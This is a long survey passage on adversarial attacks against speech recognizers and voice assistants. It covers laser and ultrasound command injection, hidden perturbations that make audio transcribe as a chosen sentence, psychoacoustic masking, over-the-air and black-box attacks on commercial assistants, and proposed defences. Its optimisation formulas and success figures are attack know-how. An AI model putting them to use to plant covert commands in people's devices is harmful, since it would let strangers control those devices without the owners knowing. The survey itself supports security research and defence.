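Light can also produce a signal in a microphone. Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020), in *Light Commands*, aimed a laser at a microphone's opening and varied the beam's brightness in step with a recorded command. The microphone's output was roughly proportional to the changes in brightness, so no squared term is needed. The response covered the whole range of human hearing.

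Light can produce a signal through a microphone's chip as well as its membrane, although people often describe the effect only as light moving the membrane. Sugawara and colleagues opened a microphone and aimed a narrow beam at its parts one by one. The strongest signal came from the chip that processes the membrane's output, where light can directly generate an electric current. When they covered the chip with opaque epoxy, aiming at it no longer produced a signal, but aiming at the membrane still did. They hypothesize that the light makes the membrane vibrate, and that attacks on complete devices combine both effects.

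The researchers tested 17 devices that used Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant or Facebook's Portal. They counted an attack as successful at a given distance only if the device recognized each test command three times in a row. The selected results show how much the devices differed. A plus sign means the corridor ended before the attack failed, and a dash means the researchers did not run that test.

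| Device | Least power needed at 30 cm | Range at 60 mW | Range at 5 mW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home | 0.5 mW | 50+ m | 110+ m |
| Ecobee 4 thermostat | 1.7 mW | 50+ m | 70 m |
| Echo Plus, first generation | 2.4 mW | 50+ m | 110+ m |
| Google Home Mini | 16 mW | 20 m | – |
| iPhone XR | 21 mW | 10 m | – |
| Samsung Galaxy S9 | 60 mW | 5 m | – |

The legal limit for a consumer laser pointer in the United States is 5 mW. The range at 60 mW appears shorter for some devices only because the researchers, for safety, tested the stronger laser in a 50-metre corridor. Where the corridor was long enough to find a limit, the attack stopped working quite suddenly. The Google Home Mini recognized 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 of 40 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres.

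The corridor tests favoured the attack, because the researchers turned each microphone towards the laser. In a more realistic test, they aimed a 5 mW laser down from a tower at a Google Home standing upright by an office window 75 metres away. The device accepted the command, even though the beam passed through closed double glazing and wobbled in the wind.

A laser can reach much farther than ultrasound and pass through a closed window, but it needs a clear line of sight to a small opening. A phone in someone's hand would be a difficult target, and the owner might notice the spot of light. An infrared beam, which is invisible to people, worked at 30 centimetres, but the researchers did not test it at longer range because of the danger to eyes.

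### Hardware remedies and devices in use

Zhang and colleagues propose microphones that suppress ultrasound, and cite the iPhone 6 Plus as an example that resists their attack well. Xia and colleagues, whose attack also failed on this phone, traced its resistance to an amplifier with low gain, which keeps the squared term weak. They don't recommend copying this design, because low gain also makes the phone worse at picking up its owner's voice. Zhang and colleagues also propose a circuit placed before the low-pass filter, where the ultrasound is still present. It would detect a modulated ultrasonic signal, extract the command it carries and subtract that command from the recording. Roy and colleagues note that an extra microphone for ultrasound would make detection easy, but existing products would need new hardware.

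Software has to detect these attacks from traces in the recording. The most useful trace is the m(t)² term from the derivation, which adds energy at very low frequencies, where a human voice has almost none. Roy and colleagues report that a detector based on this trace achieved 97% precision (the share of its alarms that were real attacks) and 98% recall (the share of attacks it caught). Xia and colleagues argue that their one-band signal can evade such detectors. They tested their own alternative only in simulation.

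Light is simpler to block. An opaque cover or internal barrier that also blocks infrared can stop a straight beam while sound bends around it. Sugawara and colleagues found that several microphone makers already coat the chip with opaque resin, though this was uncommon in smart speakers and would leave the membrane exposed. A device could also compare its microphones, because speech reaches all of them and a narrow beam reaches only one, but a wide beam could defeat this check. For attacks through a table, SciTechDaily reports that the SurfingAttack team suggests putting the phone on a tablecloth.

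Most of these remedies are researchers' proposals. Sugawara and colleagues informed Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and a major microphone supplier before publishing, but that doesn't show that any of them changed a product. The measurements date from 2017 to 2023, and devices differed so much even then that the old distances are a poor guide to a phone or speaker sold in 2026. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) still lists false sensor signals among the threats to robots and other machines that act in the physical world, though this is a judgement about risk rather than a new measurement. The experiments were demonstrations by researchers, so they show that the attacks are possible but not whether criminals have used them.

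## Small changes that make a recording transcribe as a chosen sentence

An attacker who knows a recognizer's parameters can alter a recording of ordinary speech so slightly that people still understand the speaker, but the recognizer transcribes it as a completely different sentence. The altered recording doesn't sound like noise, as a distorted command does. The attack exploits the network itself, whereas an ultrasonic command depends on a flaw in the microphone. In most of the experiments below, researchers gave the recognizer the altered recording as a file rather than playing it through a loudspeaker.

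### Houdini and its limits

An attacker who wants a recognizer to make as many mistakes as possible can't simply follow the gradient of the word error rate, because the rate counts whole words. It stays constant as the sound changes slightly, then jumps when a word in the transcript changes. *Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) multiplies the error rate by a smoothly changing probability, which depends on the gap between the recognizer's scores for the correct transcript and for the one it produced. With the smallest perturbations tried on a CTC recognizer, the word error rate was 2.3 times as high with this method as with the CTC loss, the error measure used in training.

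In a listening test, about 100 people heard the original and altered versions of a recording, then one of the two again, and had to say which it was. Cisse and colleagues report that listeners were right 53.73% of the time, which they call statistically indistinguishable from guessing (50%). However, at least nine people judged each of the 100 recordings. If that makes 900 independent judgements, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in 40, so listeners may have heard a slight difference.

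The altered recordings also worked on a recognizer that the researchers had no access to. Google Voice on an Android phone transcribed an altered recording of "her bearing was graceful and animated" as "Mary was grateful then admitted".

Houdini could move a recognizer's output towards a chosen sentence only if that sentence sounded similar to the original. In one attempt, Cisse and colleagues started from "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", aimed for "a green thank saint frenzier" and got "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded very different, the transcript was wrong but not necessarily closer to the target. They concluded that targeted attacks were much harder on speech recognizers than on the image systems they had also attacked.

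### Carlini and Wagner's attack

A year later, two of the authors of *Hidden Voice Commands* removed this restriction. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a CTC recognizer. For a recording x and a target text t, they looked for the perturbation δ that makes

‖δ‖² + c · CTC-loss(x + δ, t)

as small as possible, while the loudness of δ relative to x stays below a cap τ. The CTC loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the recognizer assigns to the target text. It falls towards zero as p approaches 1. The constant c sets how much the transcript matters compared with the size of the change.

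The target text only has to become more probable than every other text, so its probability can still be low. In one example that Carlini and Wagner plot, the transcript matched the target once the loss fell below 10. A loss of 10 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000 if the loss uses the natural logarithm.

They measure relative loudness by comparing the largest sample in each signal:

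20 · log₁₀(largest sample of δ ÷ largest sample of x)

Penalising the perturbation's largest sample directly is difficult because the penalty affects only one sample at a time, and the optimization tends to oscillate without settling. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalise the total energy ‖δ‖² and put a cap on the largest sample. They start with a high cap, find a perturbation that works, then lower the cap and continue from there until they can no longer find a solution.

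Each step needs the gradient of the loss with respect to every sample of the recording, so the attacker has to backpropagate through the network and feature extraction. Unlike feature inversion, this doesn't require inventing the missing phases, because a gradient depends only on how much each feature changes when a sample changes.

Suppose the Fourier transform gives the pair (3, 4) at some frequency, so the squared strength is 25. Raising the 3 by a small amount h raises the squared strength by about 6h. If h is 0.1, the squared strength rises by about 0.6 and its natural logarithm by about 0.6/25, or 0.024. The attacker multiplies such rates of change along the whole chain, from sample to loss, to find which way to move each sample.

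Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' speech, and randomly chose ten incorrect target texts for each. Every attack produced a transcript that matched its target exactly. Making one altered recording took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes per recording when they made ten at once.

The average distortion was −31 dB, so the largest sample of the perturbation was about 1/35 of the largest sample of the recording. Carlini and Wagner compare this to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. For 95% of the results, the distortion was between −15 dB (about 1/6) and −45 dB (about 1/180). Each additional character in the target text added about 0.1 dB of distortion.

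### A loss that ignores finished letters

The CTC loss wastes some of the perturbation. If the target is "ABCD" and the recognizer already produces "ABCX", only the last letter needs to change, but the loss also falls when the "A" becomes an even clearer "A". Carlini and Wagner's refined loss compares scores slice by slice:

max(highest score of any other label − score of the wanted label, 0)

The formula in Carlini and Wagner's paper has the two scores reversed, but their explanation makes the intention clear. If the wanted label has a score of 5 and its nearest rival has 2, the loss is zero and the optimization leaves that slice alone. If the wanted label has 3 and its rival has 4, the loss is 1. They also gave each slice its own constant c, because some letters are harder to produce than others and a single constant would have to be large enough for the hardest.

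This loss requires a known label for each slice. The researchers therefore ran the original attack first to get a sequence of labels, then reduced the perturbation while holding that sequence fixed. The average distortion fell to −38 dB, a ratio of about 1/79. However, these recordings reliably fool only a recognizer that takes the most likely label in each slice. A recognizer that uses beam search adds up the probabilities of several label sequences for the same text, and its transcript was often close to the target but not identical.

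### Fast speech, music and silence

DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 slices a second and gives each slice one label, so it can't produce more than 50 characters a second. Carlini and Wagner made recordings transcribe at this limit, with an average distortion of −18 dB, or about 1/8 of the recording's peak amplitude. Ordinary conversation, at four words a second, produces roughly 25 characters a second. A short clip can therefore be transcribed as a text that nobody could speak in the same time.

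The attack also works on recordings without speech. Carlini and Wagner made five-second clips of classical music transcribe as sentences, though this took four times as many optimization steps as speech did, and the average distortion was −20 dB, a ratio of 1/10. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing when someone was speaking, with distortion below −45 dB. They think this ability to silence speech partly explains why longer recordings were easier to attack. A long recording contains many sounds, so the attacker can silence the unwanted ones and keep those that resemble the target, whereas a short recording requires the attacker to create new sounds.

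A little random noise, too weak to disturb the transcription of normal speech, stopped these perturbations from working. Carlini and Wagner made versions that survived such noise or MP3 compression, but the perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder for noise and about 15 dB louder for MP3. None of their recordings worked when played through a loudspeaker.

They also did not run a listening test. They assumed that people would not hear a small enough perturbation, but later tests showed that people often could.

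### How one sound hides another

The lowest level at which people can hear a sound depends on its frequency. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard formula for this threshold in quiet. The formula gives about 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz, where hearing is most sensitive.

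In auditory masking, a louder sound, called the masker, raises the threshold for hearing other sounds at nearby frequencies. Masking also extends over time. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) explain in *Dompteur* that hearing needs up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover from a loud sound, and that a sound can also mask a weaker one that comes just before it. MP3 compression uses masking to save space, discarding detail that listeners wouldn't hear.

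To calculate the threshold for a recording, Qin and colleagues cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds, with a new window starting every 32 milliseconds. In each window they look for maskers. A masker must be a peak in the spectrum, lie above the threshold in quiet and be the strongest component in its neighbourhood. They measure the neighbourhood in Bark, a scale that divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands according to how well the ear separates frequencies.

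For a masker with level L at position b on the Bark scale, the threshold at its own frequency is

L − 6.025 − 0.275 · b

The threshold falls by 27 dB for each Bark below the masker's frequency. Above that frequency, it falls more slowly if the masker's level L is over 40 dB, by 27 − 0.37 · (L − 40) dB per Bark. For example, an 80 dB tone at 1,000 Hz (b ≈ 8.5) hides sounds of up to about 72 dB right next to it, up to 59 dB at 1,170 Hz (one Bark higher), but only up to 45 dB at 850 Hz (one Bark lower).

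Finally, they convert the thresholds of all the maskers and the threshold in quiet from decibels to energies, add them, and convert the sum back to decibels, which gives one threshold for every frequency in every window. This threshold is an estimate for an average listener at an assumed volume, since the attacker doesn't know how loudly someone will play the recording. Qin and colleagues set the strongest component in a window to 96 dB.

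### Keeping the perturbation below the threshold

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used masking to attack a recognizer built with Kaldi. They took their thresholds from the hearing model used in MP3 compression. At each optimization step, they compared the perturbation with the threshold at each frequency and moment, and scaled the gradient by how far the perturbation was below the threshold. If the threshold is 50 dB, a perturbation at 45 dB can still grow, but at 52 dB the gradient becomes zero and growth stops. A tolerance, λ, lets the attacker exceed the threshold by a set number of decibels.

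The Kaldi recognizer combines a neural network with an older statistical model that steps through a sequence of states, so the attacker has to decide which part of the target text belongs at which moment. Schönherr and colleagues did this with forced alignment, which speech researchers normally use to find when each sound of a known transcript occurs in a recording. Given the attacker's text instead, the method finds where in the carrier recording the sounds of that text fit best.

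They tested what each part contributes on 70 recordings. They calculated the word error rate against the attacker's text, so a low rate means a successful attack. Without using the hearing thresholds or forced alignment, the error rate was 1.43%, but the perturbation exceeded the thresholds by 11.62 dB on average. Adding the thresholds with a tolerance of 20 dB reduced the excess to 7.04 dB but raised the error rate to 64.29%. Adding forced alignment as well reduced the excess to 5.49 dB and the error rate to 36.43%.

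Schönherr and colleagues report success in up to 98% of cases in a separate test that allowed up to 5,000 steps and let perturbations exceed the threshold by up to 40 dB. When perturbations had to stay below the threshold, the attack succeeded for 91 of 100 music recordings. Running 500 steps on a ten-second recording took less than two minutes.

Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, an encoder-decoder recognizer, and put the threshold into the quantity they minimised. They found it hard to fool the network and satisfy the threshold at the same time, so they divided the work into two stages. In the first, they ignore masking and find a small perturbation that works, lowering a cap on its largest sample much as Carlini and Wagner did. In the second, they remove the cap and minimise

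recognizer's loss + α · average of max(level of δ − threshold, 0)

The average covers all frequencies. A component 10 dB below its threshold adds nothing to the sum, while one 6 dB above adds 6. The method raises α when the attack succeeds, to make the perturbation harder to hear, and lowers it when the attack fails. Without the cap, the perturbation can grow quite strong where the speech masks it.

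The test used 1,000 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, with target sentences about as long as the originals. Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered recordings exactly as the target sentences, but it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

The two success rates don't show which method is better, because the recognizers, targets and tolerances differed. Qin's result shows that producing text token by token isn't enough to make a recognizer safe, so it can't be the whole reason existing attacks failed on the speech translators Liu and colleagues studied.

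### What listeners noticed

Schönherr and colleagues ran two listening tests in a soundproofed room with headphones. In the first, 22 non-native English speakers transcribed original and altered recordings. Their word error rates for the two were practically the same, at 12.59% and 12.61%. Nobody wrote down any of the hidden command, apart from short words such as "is" and "the" that the original sentence also contained. When the researchers played the perturbation alone, no listener recognized any speech in it.

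That test shows that listeners couldn't understand the command, but not that they couldn't hear the added noise. In the second test, 30 people compared the sound quality of several versions of the same speech, music or birdsong. The researchers excluded three people for unreliable ratings. The other 27 rated the versions with masking clearly above those without it, but usually below the original. For one birdsong recording, many rated the altered versions nearly as highly as the original.

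Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded three who failed questions with obvious answers. Each person wore headphones, completed 20 tasks of one type, and could replay the recordings. For comparison, the researchers used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make a version of each recording.

| Listener's answer | Unaltered recording | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Attack with masking |
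|---|---|---|---|
| The recording contains background noise | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| The original sounds more natural than the altered version | – | 82% | 66% |
| The two recordings are identical | 85% | 24% | 76% |

The 85% is for people who heard the same unaltered recording twice. In the middle row, someone who heard no difference would be right 50% of the time.

The first question is the closest to a real attack, where the victim has no original to compare with. The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant, which supports the claim that the perturbation is practically imperceptible. But when listeners could compare, they picked the original two times out of three, so some of the perturbation was audible even though the optimization was meant to keep it below the calculated threshold. The listeners also improved by about 3% in the second half of the tasks.

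All of these listeners knew they were taking a test, and most had headphones and could replay the sound. Someone who hears a video once through a phone speaker would probably notice less.

### Why a decibel limit doesn't measure audibility

The masking thresholds show why the signal-to-noise ratio is only a rough guide to what people notice. Suppose an attacker adds a 50 dB tone to the 80 dB tone from the earlier example. At 1,170 Hz, the threshold is 59 dB, so the added tone should be inaudible. At 850 Hz, the threshold is 45 dB, so people should hear it. The signal-to-noise ratio is 30 dB in both cases.

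A cap on the largest change to any sample has a similar weakness, because it permits the same change during a pause as during a loud vowel, although only the vowel can hide it. This may explain why so many listeners heard noise in Carlini and Wagner's recordings despite the apparently small average distortion.

The two standards gave opposite results in measurements by Schönherr and colleagues. Reducing the tolerance from 20 dB to zero lowered the average signal-to-noise ratio from 21.76 to 19.38 dB, which suggests that the attack became more noticeable. It also lowered the average excess over the hearing thresholds in speech from 5.49 to 3.05 dB, which suggests the opposite. Listeners rated the recordings with zero tolerance slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

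*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern in attacks on a version of Whisper. Perturbations made with Carlini and Wagner's method had an average ratio of 26.4 dB. When the researchers then used masking to make the same perturbations harder to hear, the ratio worsened to 23.9 dB. They measured the ratio over short segments and averaged the results, which normally matches human hearing more closely than a single figure for the whole recording.

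Decibel measures can still separate a very noisy attack from a quiet one. In a listening test with 355 people, Eisenhofer and colleagues found that the segmental signal-to-noise ratio correlated with how good the recordings sounded. Decibel measures are much less reliable for deciding whether a quiet attack is inaudible, but researchers still use them that way. *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* (2025), which repeats Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, treats the signal-to-noise ratio as a way to ensure that listeners notice nothing.

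### Filtering out what people can't hear

*Imperio* (2019), a study of attacks played through loudspeakers, suggests that a recognizer could counter inaudible perturbations by discarding the parts of the sound that people can't hear. Schönherr and colleagues had already tried a simple version of this by passing their altered recordings through MP3 compression, which damaged the attacker's text but did not restore the original. They predicted that training a recognizer on compressed audio would only move the weakness into the audible range.

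Eisenhofer and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original attack, later supported this prediction. They removed the masked components before recognition and trained Kaldi on the filtered sound. The original masking attack then produced no working recordings. An attacker who accounted for the filter still succeeded, but with more audible noise. The objection is therefore correct for perturbations made without knowledge of the filter. Filtering does not rule out attacks designed around it, but it makes them easier to notice.

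The same study by Eisenhofer and colleagues suggests why masked perturbations work. Removing the inaudible parts of normal speech raised the word error rate of an ordinary Kaldi recognizer from 5.9% to 8.7%. Part of the increase may come from the unfamiliar sound of filtered audio, but the recognizer clearly responded to components that, according to the hearing model, people can't hear.

### Recognizers in 2025 and 2026

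Targeted attacks of this kind still work on newer types of recognizer when the attacker has full access. Pizarro and colleagues tested four designs, including Whisper and a CTC recognizer based on wav2vec 2.0, a network that first learns from unlabelled speech. They trained each design in three numerical formats, giving 12 English recognizers, and attacked each using 100 recordings and randomly chosen target texts. Carlini and Wagner's attack produced the exact target for all 100 recordings on ten recognizers, for 99 on another, and for 92 on a version of Whisper. The masking attack had the same success rates.

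The results depended heavily on the numerical precision at which the recognizer ran. A computer can store each number in a network with 32 bits or, to save time and memory, with 16. The choice barely affects the transcription of normal speech. But when Pizarro and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make perturbations for the 32-bit version of Whisper and then ran Whisper in a 16-bit format, 72% of the transcripts no longer matched the target. The attack succeeded again when the perturbations were optimised for all the formats at once.

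In practice, these attacks usually need a new perturbation for every recording, advance knowledge of the carrier and precise timing, according to *GhostPrefix* (2026). This makes them better suited to a video or podcast that the attacker publishes than to a live conversation. Protopopov (2026) adds in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* that even the successful attacks through loudspeakers are not truly imperceptible.

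Pizarro and colleagues trained all their recognizers themselves and tested no closed commercial system. Whisper also dates from 2022. Their results therefore show that the weakness persists in designs still in use, but they don't show how a company's newest recognizer would respond.

Causing errors is easier than forcing a chosen sentence, as it was with the Houdini attack. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that changes a speech model's internal representation of a recording and then synthesises new audio from it. Recordings made to fool the small version of Whisper also caused errors in the tiny and large versions and in other speech recognizers. People who transcribed the same recordings had a word error rate of only 5.47%.

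## Attacks that survive loudspeakers, rooms and closed commercial services

Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech transcribe recordings as sentences they chose, but they gave it the recordings as files and knew its parameters. Someone who wants to control a stranger's smart speaker has to send the sound across a room, and the company that runs the recognizer keeps its parameters secret. An attacker who wants to disrupt a live conversation also has to produce the perturbation before hearing the words it should disrupt. Researchers have made progress on all three problems, usually by accepting a louder perturbation, a lower success rate or a less ambitious goal.

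### Optimising for many rooms at once

A microphone in a room picks up a sound directly and then again as echoes. Suppose there is one echo, with half the amplitude of the direct sound and arriving 1 millisecond later. A 1,000 Hz tone completes one cycle in that time, so the echo adds to it and raises the amplitude to 1.5 times the original. A 500 Hz tone completes half a cycle, so the echo partly cancels it and reduces the amplitude to 0.5 times the original. Moving the microphone changes the delay, which changes which frequencies are strengthened or weakened. A perturbation that depends on exact sample values is unlikely to survive these changes.

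An attacker can use a room's impulse response to predict how a recording will sound there. The impulse response is what a microphone in the room records when a loudspeaker plays a very short click, and it contains the delay and strength of every echo. To make the prediction, the attacker creates a delayed and scaled copy of the recording for each echo and adds the copies together, an operation called convolution.

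Expectation over transformation uses such predictions during the optimization. Instead of making the attack work on one exact input, the attacker minimises the average loss over many randomly altered versions of it. Researchers first used the method for images that had to keep fooling a classifier after someone printed and photographed them. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, adapted it to DeepSpeech. In simplified form, they looked for the perturbation δ that minimises

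average over h and w of ℓ(f(h ∗ (x + B(δ)) + w), y) + c · ‖δ‖

Here h is an impulse response, ∗ is convolution and w is random noise. The filter B restricts the perturbation to 1,000 to 4,000 Hz, a range the researchers chose by trial because it suffered less distortion. They collected 615 impulse responses from existing databases and estimated the average from a random sample of them. A change that helps in one room and hurts in another contributes little to the average gradient, so the optimization favours changes that help in most rooms.

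Yakura and Sakuma hid phrases in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song by Owl City. They played the altered clips through a loudspeaker half a metre from a microphone in a meeting room, and also broadcast them to a portable FM radio in the same room. For every combination of music and phrase, they found a version that DeepSpeech transcribed as exactly that phrase in all ten plays through the loudspeaker and all ten over the radio.

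| Carrier | Hidden phrase | Signal-to-noise ratio | Listeners who heard something abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | "hello world" | 9.3 dB | 36% |
| Bach | "open the door" | 5.3 dB | 56% |
| Bach | "ok google" | 0.2 dB | 48% |
| Owl City | "hello world" | 11.8 dB | 32% |
| Owl City | "open the door" | 13.4 dB | 44% |
| Owl City | "ok google" | 2.6 dB | 48% |

These perturbations are far louder than those in the file attacks. At 0.2 dB, the perturbation has almost as much energy as the music. The pop song needed less change than the cello, probably because the singing already contained some useful speech sounds. The 100% success rate may be slightly too high. The researchers played about 500 intermediate versions for each combination and reported ones that had succeeded every time, so some of these may have succeeded by chance.

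Yakura and Sakuma tested what each part of the method contributes, using the phrase "hello world". The filter, the simulated echoes and the noise each failed on their own. The filter and noise worked together, but the music-to-perturbation ratio for the Bach clip was −4.2 dB, so the perturbation was stronger than the music. Adding the echoes raised the ratio to 9.3 dB, cutting the perturbation's energy by a factor of about 22.

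Twenty-five people listened to each recording three times. Some described fuzzy music or a bad phone line, but nobody heard the hidden phrase. Even when they could choose from a list of eight phrases, at most 8% picked the right one, and most said they couldn't tell.

Later work varied the simulation. Qin and colleagues calculated impulse responses from a room's dimensions, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and how long echoes last. *Imperio* draws a new simulated room at each optimization step and tests the attack on a separate impulse response, so that optimization can stop once the attack works. According to *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), other researchers have reported over-the-air attacks at up to 6 metres, even without a direct line between loudspeaker and microphone.

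### Commands hidden in songs

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *CommanderSong*, embedded voice commands in songs because a radio station or an online video can play one song to many devices at once. They attacked a recognizer built with Kaldi. Its neural network assigns a probability to each of several thousand phoneme states for every slice of sound. They ran a clear recording of the command through the network and noted the most probable state in each slice. They then used gradient descent to alter a song until its most probable states matched that sequence, while limiting how far any sample could change. To alter the song even less, they shortened the phonemes, as Carlini and colleagues had done for Sphinx.

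Yuan and colleagues combined 12 commands with 26 songs and made more than 200 altered songs. When they submitted these as files, Kaldi recognized every word of every command. The average signal-to-noise ratio for each command ranged from 14 to 18.6 dB. They describe this as a perturbation of less than 4%, too slight to notice, but the 4% refers to energy, and at 14 dB the perturbation has about a fifth of the song's amplitude.

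For the over-the-air version, they added random noise during the optimisation and did not simulate echoes. They had first recorded the noise of their own equipment, but a song optimised for that noise might work only with the same loudspeaker and microphone. In tests of two commands with three loudspeakers at 1.5 metres, success ranged from 60% to 96%, depending on the loudspeaker and command.

These percentages count words, not complete commands. One of the commands was to call a nine-digit number, and with one wrong digit the call would go to someone else. A word success rate of 60% therefore doesn't show how often the attack would have worked. The researchers also knew of no commercial device that ran Kaldi, so they recorded the songs with an iPhone and ran the recordings through Kaldi themselves.

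In a listening test with 204 people, between 15% and 28% heard something abnormal in the file versions, depending on the type of music. An average of about 65% heard something abnormal in the over-the-air versions, whose signal-to-noise ratio was below 2 dB. However, 40% attributed the noise to a loudspeaker or radio, and only 2.2% thought it came from the song itself, so a victim might hear the attack and blame the equipment. Nobody identified a word of a command in either version.

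### Imitating a closed recognizer

Yuan and colleagues also tried their songs on two products from iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech recognition company, without knowing its model. The products were an online transcription service and a phone app, and both recognized "open the door" and "good night". For "airplane mode on", the transcription service scored 66%, which probably means it recognized two of the three words, and the app scored zero. They also tried several songs on DeepSpeech, and all of them failed.

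In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) wanted a method that would work more reliably on closed services. They tried sending recordings to one of Google's speech models, training a local substitute on the transcripts, and using gradients to attack the substitute. They used about 5,100 queries, and only 25% of the attacks transferred to Google's model. Earlier researchers who used this approach on commercial image classifiers had needed only 800 queries to imitate them on simple data, and over 90% of their attacks transferred.

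They then narrowed the substitute's task to the commands they wanted to hide. They synthesised recordings of these commands, varied them, and collected the service's transcripts. About 1,500 queries were enough to train a small recognizer that roughly reproduced how the service handled those phrases. They combined it with the open Kaldi model that *CommanderSong* had attacked, which was more advanced but had not been trained on the service's transcripts. The researchers generated perturbations with both models and selected from the results.

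Chen and colleagues built substitutes for speech services from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. Most of these services correctly transcribed a hidden version of nearly every command. To attack devices, the researchers assumed that a company's device and its public service use the same or a similar recognizer. They report success for 98% of their commands on Google Assistant, Google Home, Amazon Echo and Microsoft Cortana. Some recordings also worked on Apple's Siri, although Apple offered no public transcription service for it. One hidden command told Google Assistant to navigate to the user's home.

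To get the 98% figure, Chen and colleagues counted a command as successful on a device if at least one recording made the device carry it out twice in no more than 30 plays. A recording that worked 7% of the time could pass, so the figure doesn't mean that devices obeyed 98% of the time. A recording that works so rarely could still be dangerous in a song that someone plays repeatedly.

None of the people in the *Devil's Whisper* listening test could identify a command after hearing a recording once. On their demonstration page, the researchers warn of the same priming effect that Carlini and colleagues described for their distorted commands. They had reported the attack to the companies and were waiting for replies when they published. The results apply to the products of that time, and the companies may have changed their recognizers since.

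An attacker can also target the closed service directly, without a substitute model. This is hard if the service returns only a transcript, because the attacker can rarely tell from it whether a small change helped. Occam, an attack from 2021, searches without gradients by dividing the large search into smaller ones and coordinating their results. The Occam paper reports 100% success on speech and speaker recognition services from companies including Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent. The average signal-to-noise ratio was 14.23 dB, similar to that of the *CommanderSong* files, so listeners may still notice the added noise.

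### Whether attacks transfer between recognizers

In the 2020 survey by Abdullah and colleagues, gradient-based attacks almost never transferred, even between copies of one recognizer. Chen and colleagues may have done better because they trained a substitute on the target's outputs and needed only one working recording per command. Their first attempt was closer to ordinary transfer, and its 25% success rate fits the survey better.

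Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues looked for the causes in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022). They changed one stage of the recognizer at a time and found several factors that affected transfer, including the MFCC step, recurrent networks, vocabulary size and output length. Length matters because every character of the target sentence has to survive the move to another recognizer. If each character has a 90% chance of surviving, independently of the others, a 20-character sentence survives intact only 12% of the time. An attack on an image classifier has only a single label to get right.

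*Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2023) reports an important exception. Targeted perturbations did transfer between recognizers whose networks had first learned from unlabelled speech, such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Abdullah worked on both studies, so this result is better understood as limiting the earlier finding than as refuting it. Newer designs can learn enough in common to share the same weakness.

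Xie and colleagues found a similar boundary for untargeted attacks. Perturbations made for wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's word error rate from about 2% to 19.05%, a little over half the rate they caused on wav2vec 2.0. On the small version of Whisper, the error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. Whisper differs from the other two in its input, its decoder and its training, so the experiment can't show which difference protected it. This makes closed services harder to attack in practice, because the attacker doesn't know which kind of recognizer the service uses.

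### Disturbing speech before the speaker says it

All the attacks so far start from a finished recording. In live speech, a perturbation fitted to the last word has little effect on the next one because the sounds differ. *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick, 2021) trained a network to produce the perturbation in advance.

Their network takes the last two seconds of speech and produces half a second of sound to play over speech that will start half a second later. During training, the researchers added this sound to the speech that actually followed and adjusted the network to increase DeepSpeech's CTC loss. Too many continuations are possible for the network to predict the words, so it learned from many recordings to produce sounds that disrupt a range of likely continuations. Each calculation takes the trained network only 14 milliseconds, which leaves the rest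 of the half-second delay for recording and playback.

The perturbation's largest sample was at most 0.8% of the speech's largest sample, or −42 dB by Carlini and Wagner's measure. Chiquier and colleagues compare the sound to a quiet air conditioner. They tested several ways of disrupting DeepSpeech:

| Added sound | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 11.3% |
| White noise at the same level | 12.8% |
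| White noise with 12.5 times the amplitude | 47.1% |
| Gradient attack calculated on past speech | 20.5% |
| Predictive attack | 80.2% |
| Gradient attack with the whole recording available | 100.9% |

Error rates can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. The predictive attack also raised the error rate of wav2vec 2.0, which the researchers had not used in training, from 3.8% to 28.0%. People who transcribed the disturbed speech made only 4% more errors than they did with clean speech.

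Chiquier and colleagues tested whether the network tailored its perturbations to the input speech by playing the perturbation for one recording over another. DeepSpeech's error rate fell to 35.0%, so much of the effect came from fitting the perturbation to the speaker and the preceding words. Longer words were easier to disrupt than short, common ones such as "the" and "they". Because the common words carry little information, the attack is more useful than the average error rate suggests.

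Chiquier and colleagues wanted to protect privacy by letting people talk in a room without a hidden recognizer transcribing them. They warn users not to rely on the method against untested recognizers. They demonstrated it in real rooms with only a few example recordings and gave no error rate for them. *VSMask* (2023) later used the same idea of predicting a perturbation to protect live speech against voice cloning. A sound that defeats an eavesdropper's recognizer could also disrupt live captions for someone who needs them.

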